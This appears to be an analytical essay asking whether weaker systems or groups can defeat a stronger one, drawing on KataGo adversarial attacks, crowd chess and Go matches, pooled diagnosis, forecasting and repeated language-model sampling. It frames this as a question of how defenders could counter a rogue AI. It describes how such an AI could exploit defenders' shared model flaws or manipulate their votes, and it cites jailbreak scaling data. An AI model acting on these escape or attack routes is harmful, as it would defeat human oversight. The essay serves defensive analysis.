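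Jones checked whether circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, had distorted his Hex ratings by having every network play against a single top network. The pattern was much the same, with ratings rising about 600 points for each tenfold increase in compute instead of 500. Jones had not trained any network to exploit another, so the check provides little evidence about deliberate attacks.

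### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, using about half as much computing as its original training. It then won 47% of its games against a network that used 4,096 visits.

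Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on such positions. The second was nine rounds of training attackers and defenders in turn. The third was a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, whereas KataGo's usual type of neural network builds up its view from small neighbourhoods. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

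| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attackers used some variant of the ring. The exception, which won 91% of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then used the rule against repeating a position. Its training took 6% as much computing as KataGo's. The attacker that won 81% of its games was trained with less than 5% as much computing as its opponent, although it won only 4% when that opponent had 4,096 visits.

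The defences made attacks harder, and the win rates at high search are well below the original 97%. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Each defence worked against the attacks in its training games but failed against new variants that a human would find just as easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suggest training on a much larger collection of attacks, or updating the defending program while someone is looking for flaws in it.

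### Would defenders get the practice?

KataGo's defeat shows that a weaker system can beat a stronger one by practicing against it, without large numbers of copies. The adversary could play KataGo about a million times, run KataGo's network on any position and begin with weaker versions of KataGo, while KataGo never learned from the games.

Defenders might have some of this. The company that trained a rogue AI would probably still have a copy of its weights, along with earlier versions, and could run them in isolation. But Go has exact rules and a clear result, and a million losses harm nobody. A simulated cyberattack would be less faithful to the real situation, and a flaw that appeared only in the simulation would be useless. The copy would also go out of date if the rogue AI retrained itself, just as the first ring attack stopped working when KataGo's training changed.

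Newer methods of attack may need much less training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations in which a trained agent plays badly, without first training an opponent to exploit that agent. The method still needs an agent to test.

Defenders without a copy could practise on a similar system. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. That is more than even the best humans usually manage but far below 97%. Human players who understood the trick did much better than the adversary against other programs, so people who understand a flaw may be better at exploiting it in a new system than a program trained on the original one.

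A rogue AI could use the same method against the defenders, and might find it easier than they would. Many of the defenders' models would be for sale or free to download, so it could practise on them for as long as it liked. If the defenders ran thousands of copies of one model, every copy would share its flaws.

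## Crowds and teams against one champion

Chess and Go champions have occasionally played a single game against a group of weaker players. People in a group can vote on a move, as chess engines can, but they can also discuss the position, check each other's ideas and decide whom to trust. Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands in a long, hard-fought game in 1999, and Magnus Carlsen drew with a much larger crowd in 2025. In 2017, five of the world's best Go players consulted each other in a game against AlphaGo and lost.

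### Kasparov against the World

Microsoft hosted the Kasparov game on its gaming site from 21 June to 22 October 1999. Kasparov played White, and anyone could vote on Black's moves. The crowd, called the World, played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. Kasparov's move appeared every second day at 3 pm, and people could vote until 9 the next morning (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*).

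Microsoft worried that the match would be one-sided, because the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an online crowd in 1996. It therefore recruited four coaches aged 14 to 19 (Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz) to recommend moves, and it set up a discussion forum. According to *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999), 90 to 95% of the voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest gathered on the forum, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts.

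Krush, who was 15, connected the forum to the voters. On move 10 she proposed a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. She had studied it for over a week and had e-mailed Pähtz, who also recommended it. According to a chess column in The Independent, the voters followed the two girls against the advice of the two boys. The move won with 53% of the vote, and Kasparov later called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess". After the vote, Microsoft asked the coaches to stop coordinating.

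Krush also kept a public analysis tree, which recorded possible moves, the replies to them and the best arguments for and against each. Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* argues that the tree was critical because people no longer wasted time on ideas that someone else had already refuted. Stronger players began sending her their analysis, including Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won a world championship while the game was going on. Her recommendations won every vote from move 10 to move 50, though sometimes narrowly.

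| Move | Krush's choice | Main rival | Coaches who backed the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 43% | 35% | All three others |
| 26 | 42.6% | 42.1% | All three others |
| 36 | 37.7% | 37.1% | Bacrot and Felecan |
| 51 | 34% | 39% | Pähtz |
| 58 | 44% | 49% | Bacrot and Pähtz |

If 5,000 people voted on move 26, about 25 votes decided it. About 30 votes decided move 36, where the forum believed the alternative lost by force.

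After move 50, Kasparov had a queen and one pawn, the World had a queen and two pawns, and the position was a draw with perfect play. The World's prepared move then lost a close vote on move 51, and another close vote on move 52 chose a king move that Marko and Haworth thought was probably what weakened the World's position decisively. But endgame tables, which list the perfect-play result of every position with few enough pieces, have since shown that the World could still have drawn after both moves.

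On move 54, the voters followed Krush's recommendation to give up a pawn, which lost the game. The other three coaches were split between two queen moves, either of which would have drawn. On earlier moves, the voters had done well to follow Krush against all three.

On move 58, an e-mail failure kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the voters chose a move that forum members already knew was losing. Many voters blamed the organisers for the defeat, but Krush's move would also have lost against perfect play. Kasparov announced a forced checkmate on move 62, and 51% of the voters voted to resign.

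Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. In September, with the game more than half over, he told a press conference he had no idea how it would turn out. He had helped start the event, so he had some reason to praise it, but his analysis supports his account of how hard the game was. After the game he published what he said was a forced win against Krush's choice on move 58, but a mistake in his analysis was later found using endgame tables.

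He also got occasional advice from two strong players, used a chess program, and read the World's forum during the game. The World used programs too, so the match was not quite a crowd of humans against one man.

### Carlsen against the World

More than 143,000 people signed up to play Carlsen on Chess.com in April and May 2025. They cast 508,000 votes over six weeks and 32 moves (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). That is about 16,000 votes per move, or roughly one for every nine people who signed up. Each side had 24 hours per move (The Pioneer, *Magnus forced into draw in showdown against 'the world'*), and Carlsen played White. Five coaches, one of them a grandmaster, guided the discussion.

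They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. The World nearly lost a piece on move 5, when 35% of the voters chose a bishop move that would have given one away for nothing. The move that won the vote was only 700 votes ahead.

On move 12, the World advanced a pawn, which pleased Carlsen. He later realised it was a good move, because he had missed an idea that let Black equalise three moves afterwards. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, said the team felt demoralised after the move. It then decided to resist for as long as possible, and people began to warn each other about losing moves. The sides exchanged pieces until only the queens and some pawns remained. The World then kept giving check until the same position had occurred three times, which made the game a draw.

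Carlsen thought he had a slight advantage early on, then played imprecisely and never got another chance. He described the World's play as "very, very sound chess" but not especially enterprising.

### Five professionals against AlphaGo

On 26 May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, AlphaGo played a team of five world champions: Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang. All five held the top professional rank of 9 dan. The rules let them talk throughout the game, so they did not need to vote. Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) shows them planning a move together. AlphaGo won after 254 moves.

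Playing as a team of five was not obviously an advantage against AlphaGo. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* suggests that playing five against one put more pressure on the team. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, presented the game as a challenge in working together against the program's unusual style.

In the other match that day, two professionals played each other, each alternating moves with a copy of AlphaGo. According to a report by the American Go Association (2017), David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, compared the match to four painters sharing a canvas. Gu Li, who lost that match and then commentated on the team game, said that games like these would give players new ideas. Neither remark is evidence that consultation makes a team stronger.

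### Why a vote avoids most blunders

Peter Rohde, who had voted in the Kasparov game, was puzzled that the World did so well. In a comment on Nielsen's essay, he reasoned that most voters were too weak to judge between the coaches' moves and so chose among them almost at random. Such a crowd should play no better than its coaches.

Another commenter, Steven, answered part of this. A chess position has about 30 legal moves. If half the voters choose at random among all of them, each bad move gets less than 2% of the vote. If the other half divide evenly between two sensible moves, each of those gets more than 25%, so the bad votes hardly affect which move wins. The real game had plenty of bad votes. On one turn, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

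Voting works as long as people make different mistakes. On move 5 against Carlsen, thousands of people chose the same losing move because it looked natural, and the crowd of 140,000 came within 700 votes of giving away a piece. As with the jury theorem, a larger crowd making the same mistake would have been no safer.

Scattered mistakes also don't explain how a crowd could play better than its coaches, because somebody has to find better moves and persuade the voters to play them. Steven thought Krush and Khalifman had done nearly all the useful work, and the thousands of others mattered only because they followed good advice. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions, which all went through Krush.

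There is evidence for both views. Several of the World's best ideas came from individual grandmasters, such as Khalifman's pawn move on move 18. But on move 19 the forum found a flaw in the analysis of Khalifman's group, the Grandmaster School in St Petersburg, and the World rejected the group's recommendation. For long stretches the analysis came from a handful of masters and dozens of amateurs with chess programs, so the number of people who improved the World's play was probably in the dozens.

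The number of voters doesn't predict the results either. In 2024, about 70,000 people played the former champion Viswanathan Anand on Chess.com, and he checkmated them on move 24 (McShane, 2024, *The Spectator*). The World team of 1999, with about 5,000 votes per move, lasted 62 moves against a stronger player.

Steven guessed that, with a day for each move, Kasparov would be about equal to two grandmasters rated 2500 who analysed together, and would be the underdog against three. Steven was a strong amateur and had no data for this, but a small team of experts is a more plausible match for a champion than any number of average players.

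### Plans and draws

A vote on each move makes it hard to follow a plan. Krush pointed out that every two days the World had to find the best move and then get people to vote for it. When voters chose a different move, the analysis behind the rejected one was often useless.

For example, the forum had worked out the fatal pawn sacrifice on move 54 for a different position, one that would have arisen if Krush's king move had won the vote on move 52. The sacrifice would have drawn in that position, but the voters chose a different king move, and the king ended up in a corner where the sacrifice lost. A single player could have made the same mistake, but would probably not have prepared one defence in depth and then chosen another.

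Votes are also open to manipulation. Someone claimed to have rigged the World's vote on move 51, and Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Martin Sims, a participant from New Zealand, then voted repeatedly for a move that gave away the queen and got it about 5% of the vote by himself, which was as large as the margin on move 51. Defenders who let many AI systems vote would have to prevent the rogue AI from adding votes of its own.

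None of these crowds won. Carlsen's opponents drew, and Kasparov's had a drawn position as late as move 54. Carlsen had also drawn an online game against a Norwegian newspaper's readers in 2002, when he was 11. Voting helps a crowd avoid serious mistakes, which is most of what a draw requires. Winning usually takes a plan for creating problems for a champion who makes few mistakes. The professionals in Wuzhen couldn't play for a draw, the easier result, because modern Go scoring prevents ties.

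### How large the gaps were

Kasparov was about 300 to 400 Elo points above Krush, by Steven's estimate, and about 150 above Khalifman. By the Elo formula, Krush alone would score 9 to 15% against him on average, and Khalifman about 30%. The World's best contributors therefore had a realistic chance of at least a draw without anyone else's help.

AlphaGo was much further ahead. The version that played in Wuzhen had won 60 online games in a row against professionals a few months earlier, and it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, 3–0 that same week. A player with a 5% chance of winning each game would lose 60 in a row only about one time in 20, so the gap was probably at least 500 points. If consulting had added 200 points to the team's strength, about as much as Ingo Althöfer's best trios gained from choosing between two chess programs, the team would still have been at least 300 points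 behind. Its expected score would have been 15% or less, so it would probably have lost whether or not consultation helped.

The Go match may be the closer comparison for defenders who have only older AI models. Kasparov's opponents included people nearly as good as he was, and the crowd had to find them and listen to them. If every model available to the defenders is far weaker than the rogue AI, they have no equivalent of Khalifman to find.

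### Single games, slow play and engines

Each match was a single game, which is very little evidence. A player rated 300 points lower has an expected score of 15%, which means drawing about three games in ten if they never win. Carlsen's draw could therefore have happened even if the World had played no better than one strong grandmaster.

The slow pace may explain part of the crowds' success. Much of a champion's advantage comes from preparation and quick mental calculation, but with a day per move, anyone can look things up and try out variations on a board. Steven said that he had trouble beating e-mail opponents rated 1,000 points below him, though he could beat such players blindfolded at normal speed. To separate the effects of time and team size, Kasparov would have had to play Krush alone at one move every two days.

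Engine help is a bigger problem for the Carlsen game. In 1999, programs were useful but unreliable, and their suggestions in the final endgame were worthless. By 2025, a free program could beat any human, so a few voters who posted its moves on the forum would have added a superhuman player to the crowd. TarjeiJS doesn't mention whether the rules allowed engines, and a ban would have been nearly impossible to enforce among 143,000 people at home. The vote on move 5 suggests most people weren't using an engine, at least then, because any engine would have rejected the bishop move immediately.

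## Pooled experts against the best individual

The chess and Go matches were all single games. Medicine and forecasting offer hundreds or thousands of cases with known answers, so researchers can measure how accuracy changes as a group grows. They can also test whether the group beats its best member or a better-qualified outsider, which is harder than beating its average member.

### Doctors who never met

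In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on teaching cases. They took 1,572 cases and ten people's answers to each. Each person had worked alone and submitted a ranked list of diagnoses, which counted as correct if the right diagnosis was in the top three.

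To combine several lists, the researchers gave each person's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. They added up the weights for each diagnosis and took the three with the highest totals as the group's answer.

| People pooled | Correct diagnosis in the top three |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 80.3% |
| 9 | 85.6% |

More than half the gain came from the second person. Nine independent voters of this accuracy would reach only 78% in a majority vote between two options. The doctors probably did better because wrong diagnoses are spread over many diseases, while correct ones match. A group is also more likely than one person to fill all three places on its list, but that explains little of the gain. When Barnett and colleagues counted only each person's first choice and the group's top diagnosis, nine people still beat one by 19.7 points.

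On 166 cases in their own specialties, 54 specialists scored 66.3%. Groups of doctors from other fields did better when their answers were pooled, scoring 77.7% with two doctors and 85.5% with nine. This is only weak evidence that numbers can offset lower quality, because the doctors barely differed in quality. Individual doctors from other fields scored 63.9%, and the 2.4-point gap between them and the specialists was well within the margin of error.

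Fully qualified physicians also did no better than doctors still in training. A written teaching case already contains the important symptoms and test results, so it may not test much of what experts do better, such as deciding what to ask and which tests to order. The study therefore shows that pooling helps people of similar ability, but it provides little evidence about large gaps in ability.

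Pooling written answers also requires deciding when two answers mean the same thing. Two of the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a diagnosis matched the correct one, even after agreeing on guidelines. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes a way to automate the matching with a standard dictionary of medical terms.

### When the best doctor should decide alone

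Pooled decisions can be more accurate than those of the best member of a group. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) combined radiologists' independent decisions on whether to recall a patient after a mammogram. The pooled decisions caught more cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms, and they outperformed the best radiologist. In skin cancer diagnosis, Innovations Report's *Combining Dermatologists' Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* says three pooled opinions were enough to beat the best individual. Accuracy stopped improving at about ten opinions, as one would expect if doctors tend to misjudge the same cases.

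Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, examined when pooling doctors' judgments beats relying on the best doctor. Using more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors, they tested two rules, following the majority and following the most confident doctor. Pooling beat the best doctor mainly when the doctors were about equally accurate. In the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, Ralf Kurvers advises that it makes more sense to rely on the best diagnostician if abilities differ too much.

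The same was true of the chess engines that voted on moves. A group of three shows how similar the members have to be. Suppose the best doctor is right with probability P, each of two colleagues is right with probability q, all three judge independently, and there are two possible diagnoses. The majority differs from the best doctor only when both colleagues disagree with her. They correct a mistake of hers with probability (1−P)q² and wrongly overrule her with probability P(1−q)². The vote improves on her judgment only if

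q / (1−q) > √( P / (1−P) )

so each colleague's odds of being right must exceed the square root of hers.

| Accuracy of the best doctor | Accuracy each colleague needs for the vote to help |
|---|---|
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Weighted voting avoids this where the doctors' accuracies are known.

Defenders against a rogue AI face a harder version of this problem, because the strongest system would not be voting with them. Three independent, equally accurate voters deciding by majority must each be right about 80% of the time to match an outsider who is right 90% of the time, and about 94% of the time to match one who is right 99% of the time.

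### Forecasters, crowds and bots

In the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others asked thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. They called the best volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 result by Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Part of this large gap may come from working in good teams. The result also doesn't show how many regular forecasters it would take to match one superforecaster.

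A bigger crowd might not help. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos found that small crowds can beat both individuals and large crowds when most questions are easy but some are surprisingly hard (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?*, 2018). Most people are wrong on the hard ones, such as elections with unexpected results.

For example, suppose that four in five questions are easy and the rest are hard, and that each person is right 80% of the time on the easy ones and 40% of the time on the hard ones. One person averages 72%. A majority vote of 5 people gets 82%, 13 people get 84% and 101 people get only 80%. The large crowd is almost always right on the easy questions and wrong on the hard ones. A small crowd makes a few more mistakes on the easy questions but is sometimes right on the hard ones by luck.

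Choosing a team's members matters as well as limiting their number. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which developers' AI forecasting bots answer the same questions as a panel of professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of bots with a team of ten professionals. The ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the humans, a statistical tie. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Adding 264 mostly weaker bots therefore lowered the team's score by far more than the gap between the best bots and the humans.

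The bot team's deficit fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) was still projecting that AI systems would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. But the best individuals are still human. In the summer 2026 tournament, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

Other comparisons favour the AI systems more. In September 2026, AI forecasters took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to hundreds of entrants. Some of the best systems combine language models from different companies. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) also reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own benchmark. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but a year earlier he had argued that language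 models could not compete with the best humans.

These results concern questions about whether something will happen, but defenders would often need to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts think the systems still trail the top superforecasters on them.

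### Puzzles with an answer anyone can check

The doctors and most of the forecasters did not talk to each other before their answers were pooled. People who work together can also build on each other's ideas, and the psychologist Patrick Laughlin designed a puzzle to measure how much this helps.

In his letters-to-numbers problem, ten letters stand for the ten digits in an unknown order. On each trial, the solvers propose a sum in letters and get the answer in letters. They then guess what one or more letters stand for and learn whether they are right. If D + D gives the two-letter answer BG, for instance, B must be 1, because two digits can't add up to 20 or more. A cleverer move is to add all ten letters, because the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45 and the answer therefore reveals the letters for both 4 and 5.

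*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), by Laughlin, Hatch, Silver and Boh, compared groups of two to five people with the best of the same number of individuals working alone. The best of three individuals already benefits from three separate attempts, so if a group of three still does better, working together must add something beyond extra attempts.

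Groups of three, four and five all needed fewer trials and proposed more complex sums than the best of the same number of individuals working alone. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found that groups of three had the same advantage over the best individuals on a similar puzzle.

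Laughlin, quoted in ScienceBlog's *groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, explains that groups are good at finding and adopting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. On this puzzle, one person who sees the trick of adding all ten letters can prove to the others that it works, so they don't have to trust that person or outvote anyone. That may also be why adding more people stopped helping so soon, since another person who could have had the idea adds little once someone in the group has it.

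### Does diversity trump ability?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported the stronger result that a team picked at random from a varied population could outperform a team of its best individuals. Page's explanation, in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, is that the best problem solvers tend to approach a problem in similar ways, so each may add little to the others' work.

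Their computer model puts 2,000 points on a circle and gives each a random height. A problem solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes from 1 to 20, such as (12, 4, 13). This solver checks the point 12 steps ahead, then 4, then 13, moves whenever the new point is higher, and stops when none of its steps leads upwards. In a team, each member continues from the point where the previous one stopped. A team of ten randomly chosen solvers reached higher points than a team of the ten best individual solvers out of all 6,840 possible.

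The mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation, and her example teams in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* show why the random team did better. The ten best solvers had only 10 different step sizes between them, while the ten random solvers had 19. A team with m different step sizes gets stuck at a point only if that point is higher than all m points within reach, which has a probability of 1/(m+1) on a random landscape. The best team can therefore get stuck in about 180 places, the random team in about 100, and a single solver in about 500.

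The model keeps the capability gap small because every solver has exactly three step sizes. A single solver with all 20 step sizes would get stuck about as rarely as any team could. Thompson also points out that a program checking all 2,000 points would always find the highest one, so no team could beat it.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes that no solver ever makes the result worse, that every solver sometimes fails, and that a single solver is best on average. It also assumes that running the same solver again from where it stopped achieves nothing, and that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, another can improve the result.

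Thompson argues that, once a technical error is corrected, the conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions. Her example has six kinds of solver, with unlimited copies of each. Fifty solvers drawn at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always find the answer. The best fifty out of 10,000 will almost certainly all be copies of the best kind, so together they do no better than one.

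The theorem gives a reason not to rely on many identical copies, but it doesn't show that weaker systems can beat a stronger one. The winning team of fifty includes the best solver. Defenders would have a team without that solver, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a team always finds the answer.

Thompson also disputed that diversity explained the simulation's result. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing two lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) counted as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When she built teams with maximum diversity by this measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness.

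Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity was the cause, but researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. The number of different step sizes in Thompson's own examples seems to support him. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects Thompson's mathematical objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but calls her point about randomness valuable.

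The wider claim has held up less well. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the result depends on how random the landscape is. This makes sense, because on a completely random landscape the height of one point doesn't help predict the heights of its neighbours, so there is little for an expert to know. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models provide no reliable evidence of when.

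### How many to include

In both the Hong–Page model and Laughlin's puzzles, the people or programs in a group can recognise a better answer as soon as one of them finds it. A weak member wastes some effort but can't make the result worse, so there is little reason to leave anyone out. It matters much more that members fail in different places than that they have similar skill.

In diagnosis and forecasting, nobody can check the answer when the group has to decide. Every member's judgment affects the result, so the members need to be about equally good and make different mistakes. Defenders facing such questions would do better to pool a few of their best models, preferably ones that err on different questions, than to pool every model they have. When they can test an answer, as with a suspected software flaw, they can let all of their models try.

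## Many attempts by a weaker language model

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so running it again on the same problem can produce a different answer. If a program can test the answers, a weak model can try hundreds of times and needs only one success. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from open-source projects. To solve one, a model has to edit the code so that the project's tests pass.

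The weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. When it made 250 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt passed the tests on 56% of them. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% with one attempt at each.

That system also used different software for finding and editing code, so the comparison isn't purely between models. When Brown and colleagues gave every model the same tools, five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the problems, more than one attempt by GPT-4o (24.0%) or Claude (26.7%). The five attempts cost $10.80 for the whole set, compared with $39 for the single attempt by GPT-4o and $51 for Claude's.

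The 56% is coverage, as judged by the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new bug usually has no such tests for picking the right attempt.

### Why extra attempts help less and less

The model solved 15.9% of the 300 bugs in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts. If all the bugs had been equally hard, five attempts would have solved 58%, about twice as many as five attempts actually solved. The shortfall was larger for Gemma-2B, a very small model, on programming-contest problems. It solved 0.02% in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000, but 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% if the problems had been equally hard.

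Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a power law. For k attempts it is roughly

−log(coverage) ≈ a · k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. Once coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. That share then halves each time the number of attempts grows by a factor of 2^(1/b), which is 2 if b is 1, 4 if b is 0.5, and 16 if b is 0.25.

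On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than the power law seen across a whole set of problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this difference by the way success rates vary between problems. After k attempts, a model has solved nearly all the problems on which its success rate per attempt is well above 1/k, and hardly any of those on which it is well below. Further attempts mostly solve problems with success rates just below 1/k, so progress depends on how many problems there are at each level of difficulty.

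They proved that the power law appears when the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) for small p. They also proved that, under mild conditions, it appears only then. The share of problems with a success rate below a small value t is then proportional to t^b. For example, if b is 0.5 and 100 attempts leave 20% of the problems unsolved, 400 attempts leave about 10% and 10,000 leave about 2%.

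The explanation also accounts for an exception in data on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests). The success rate over repeated attempts followed a power law against Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini but improved faster than that against Llama 3 8B. Every request worked on Llama within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no long tail of very hard requests to slow the average down.

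Schaeffer and colleagues also use the pattern for forecasting. They fit a curve to the success rates from a modest number of attempts and calculate what many more attempts would achieve. On artificial data, this estimated the exponent b as accurately as the usual method, with a hundredth to a ten-thousandth of the computing. Defenders could use it to estimate an exchange rate before running all the attempts, but the forecast relies on an assumption about problems the model has not yet solved. A pure power law implies that enough attempts will solve every problem, so it doesn't allow for problems the model can never solve.

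### How many attempts one better attempt is worth

Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts and found that models from one family had curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways. On that scale, a sideways shift means the smaller model needs a constant multiple of the larger model's attempts to reach the same coverage. If a small model needs 10 attempts to match one attempt by a larger model, it needs about 100 to match 10. The weaker side can therefore match a single attempt by the stronger side, but if the stronger side also retries, the weaker side needs the same multiple of all those attempts.

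The number of attempts a weaker model needs to match one by a stronger model depends on the task. Llama 3 has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the larger one uses roughly nine times as much computing per word. With equal computing, the smaller model had higher coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) on two sets of maths word problems and on formal proofs, so on those tasks it needed fewer than about nine attempts to match one by the larger model. On programming contest problems, the larger model almost always had higher coverage for the same computing.

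In Brown and colleagues' tests, more attempts did not always make up for a weaker model. Pythia, a family of small research models, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each, so the success rate on each problem is probably below 0.03%. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code.

One of the same models, with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the competition-style maths problems in the MATH dataset with one attempt at each, and reached 57% coverage with 10,000. Guessing may account for some of this increase. Brown and colleagues checked only the final answer on MATH, which is often a small whole number, so 10,000 attempts will get many problems right by luck. Luck helps much less in programming contests, because a program has to give the right output for many different inputs.

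### Choosing among the attempts

A proof checker or a set of tests can pick out the right attempt automatically. Without such a check, most of the gain from repeated attempts can disappear. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems after 100 attempts and for 98.4% after 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing an answer by majority vote, by the score from a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and by a combination of the two. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the method that improved the most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting stops improving because a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts never becomes the most common one.

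Sunkaraneni and colleagues, whose proof that blind spots put a ceiling on coverage came up earlier, did much better with a more careful procedure. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports checked by tests that the system cannot see. For each bug the model wrote eight patches independently. The same model then judged them in two stages:

- As a critic, it looked at one patch at a time and answered whether the patch fixes the bug without breaking anything else. It did this five times for each patch, and patches with no favourable answers dropped out.
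- As a comparator, it looked at two patches at a time and named the better one. Models tend to favour whichever option comes first, so it saw each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if both answers agreed. The patch with the most wins became the final answer.

One attempt solved 67.0% of the bugs, eight attempts included a correct patch for 79.0%, and the selected patch was correct for 76.4%. Selection therefore recovered 78% of the possible gain. The 67.0% comes from a separate run, and measured from the eight attempts' own average of 68.4%, selection recovered about 75%. Perfect selection would have solved only 13 more bugs, because the other 105 unsolved bugs had no correct patch among the eight attempts.

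Some of the problems a model leaves unsolved are in its blind spots, and it cannot solve these in any number of attempts. It could solve the others but happened not to, and more attempts reduce their number. This number falls exponentially if every solvable problem has at least some minimum success rate, and more slowly, much as in Schaeffer and colleagues' power law, if many success rates are close to zero. Solving problems in the blind spots takes a different model, different instructions or better tools.

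Some of the 105 tasks may be faulty. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a related set, had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same patch.

#### The error bound

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also proved how far repeated judging can compensate for a weak judge. Suppose that there are k attempts, that each wrong one has at least a probability β of being rejected each time a critic looks at it, and that critics never reject a right one. Suppose also that a comparator prefers a right attempt to a wrong one with probability at least ½ + σ. With m looks by the critic at each attempt and r comparisons of each pair, the chance of ending up with a wrong answer is at most

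(chance that all k attempts are wrong) + k² · (1−β)^m · e^(−2rσ²)

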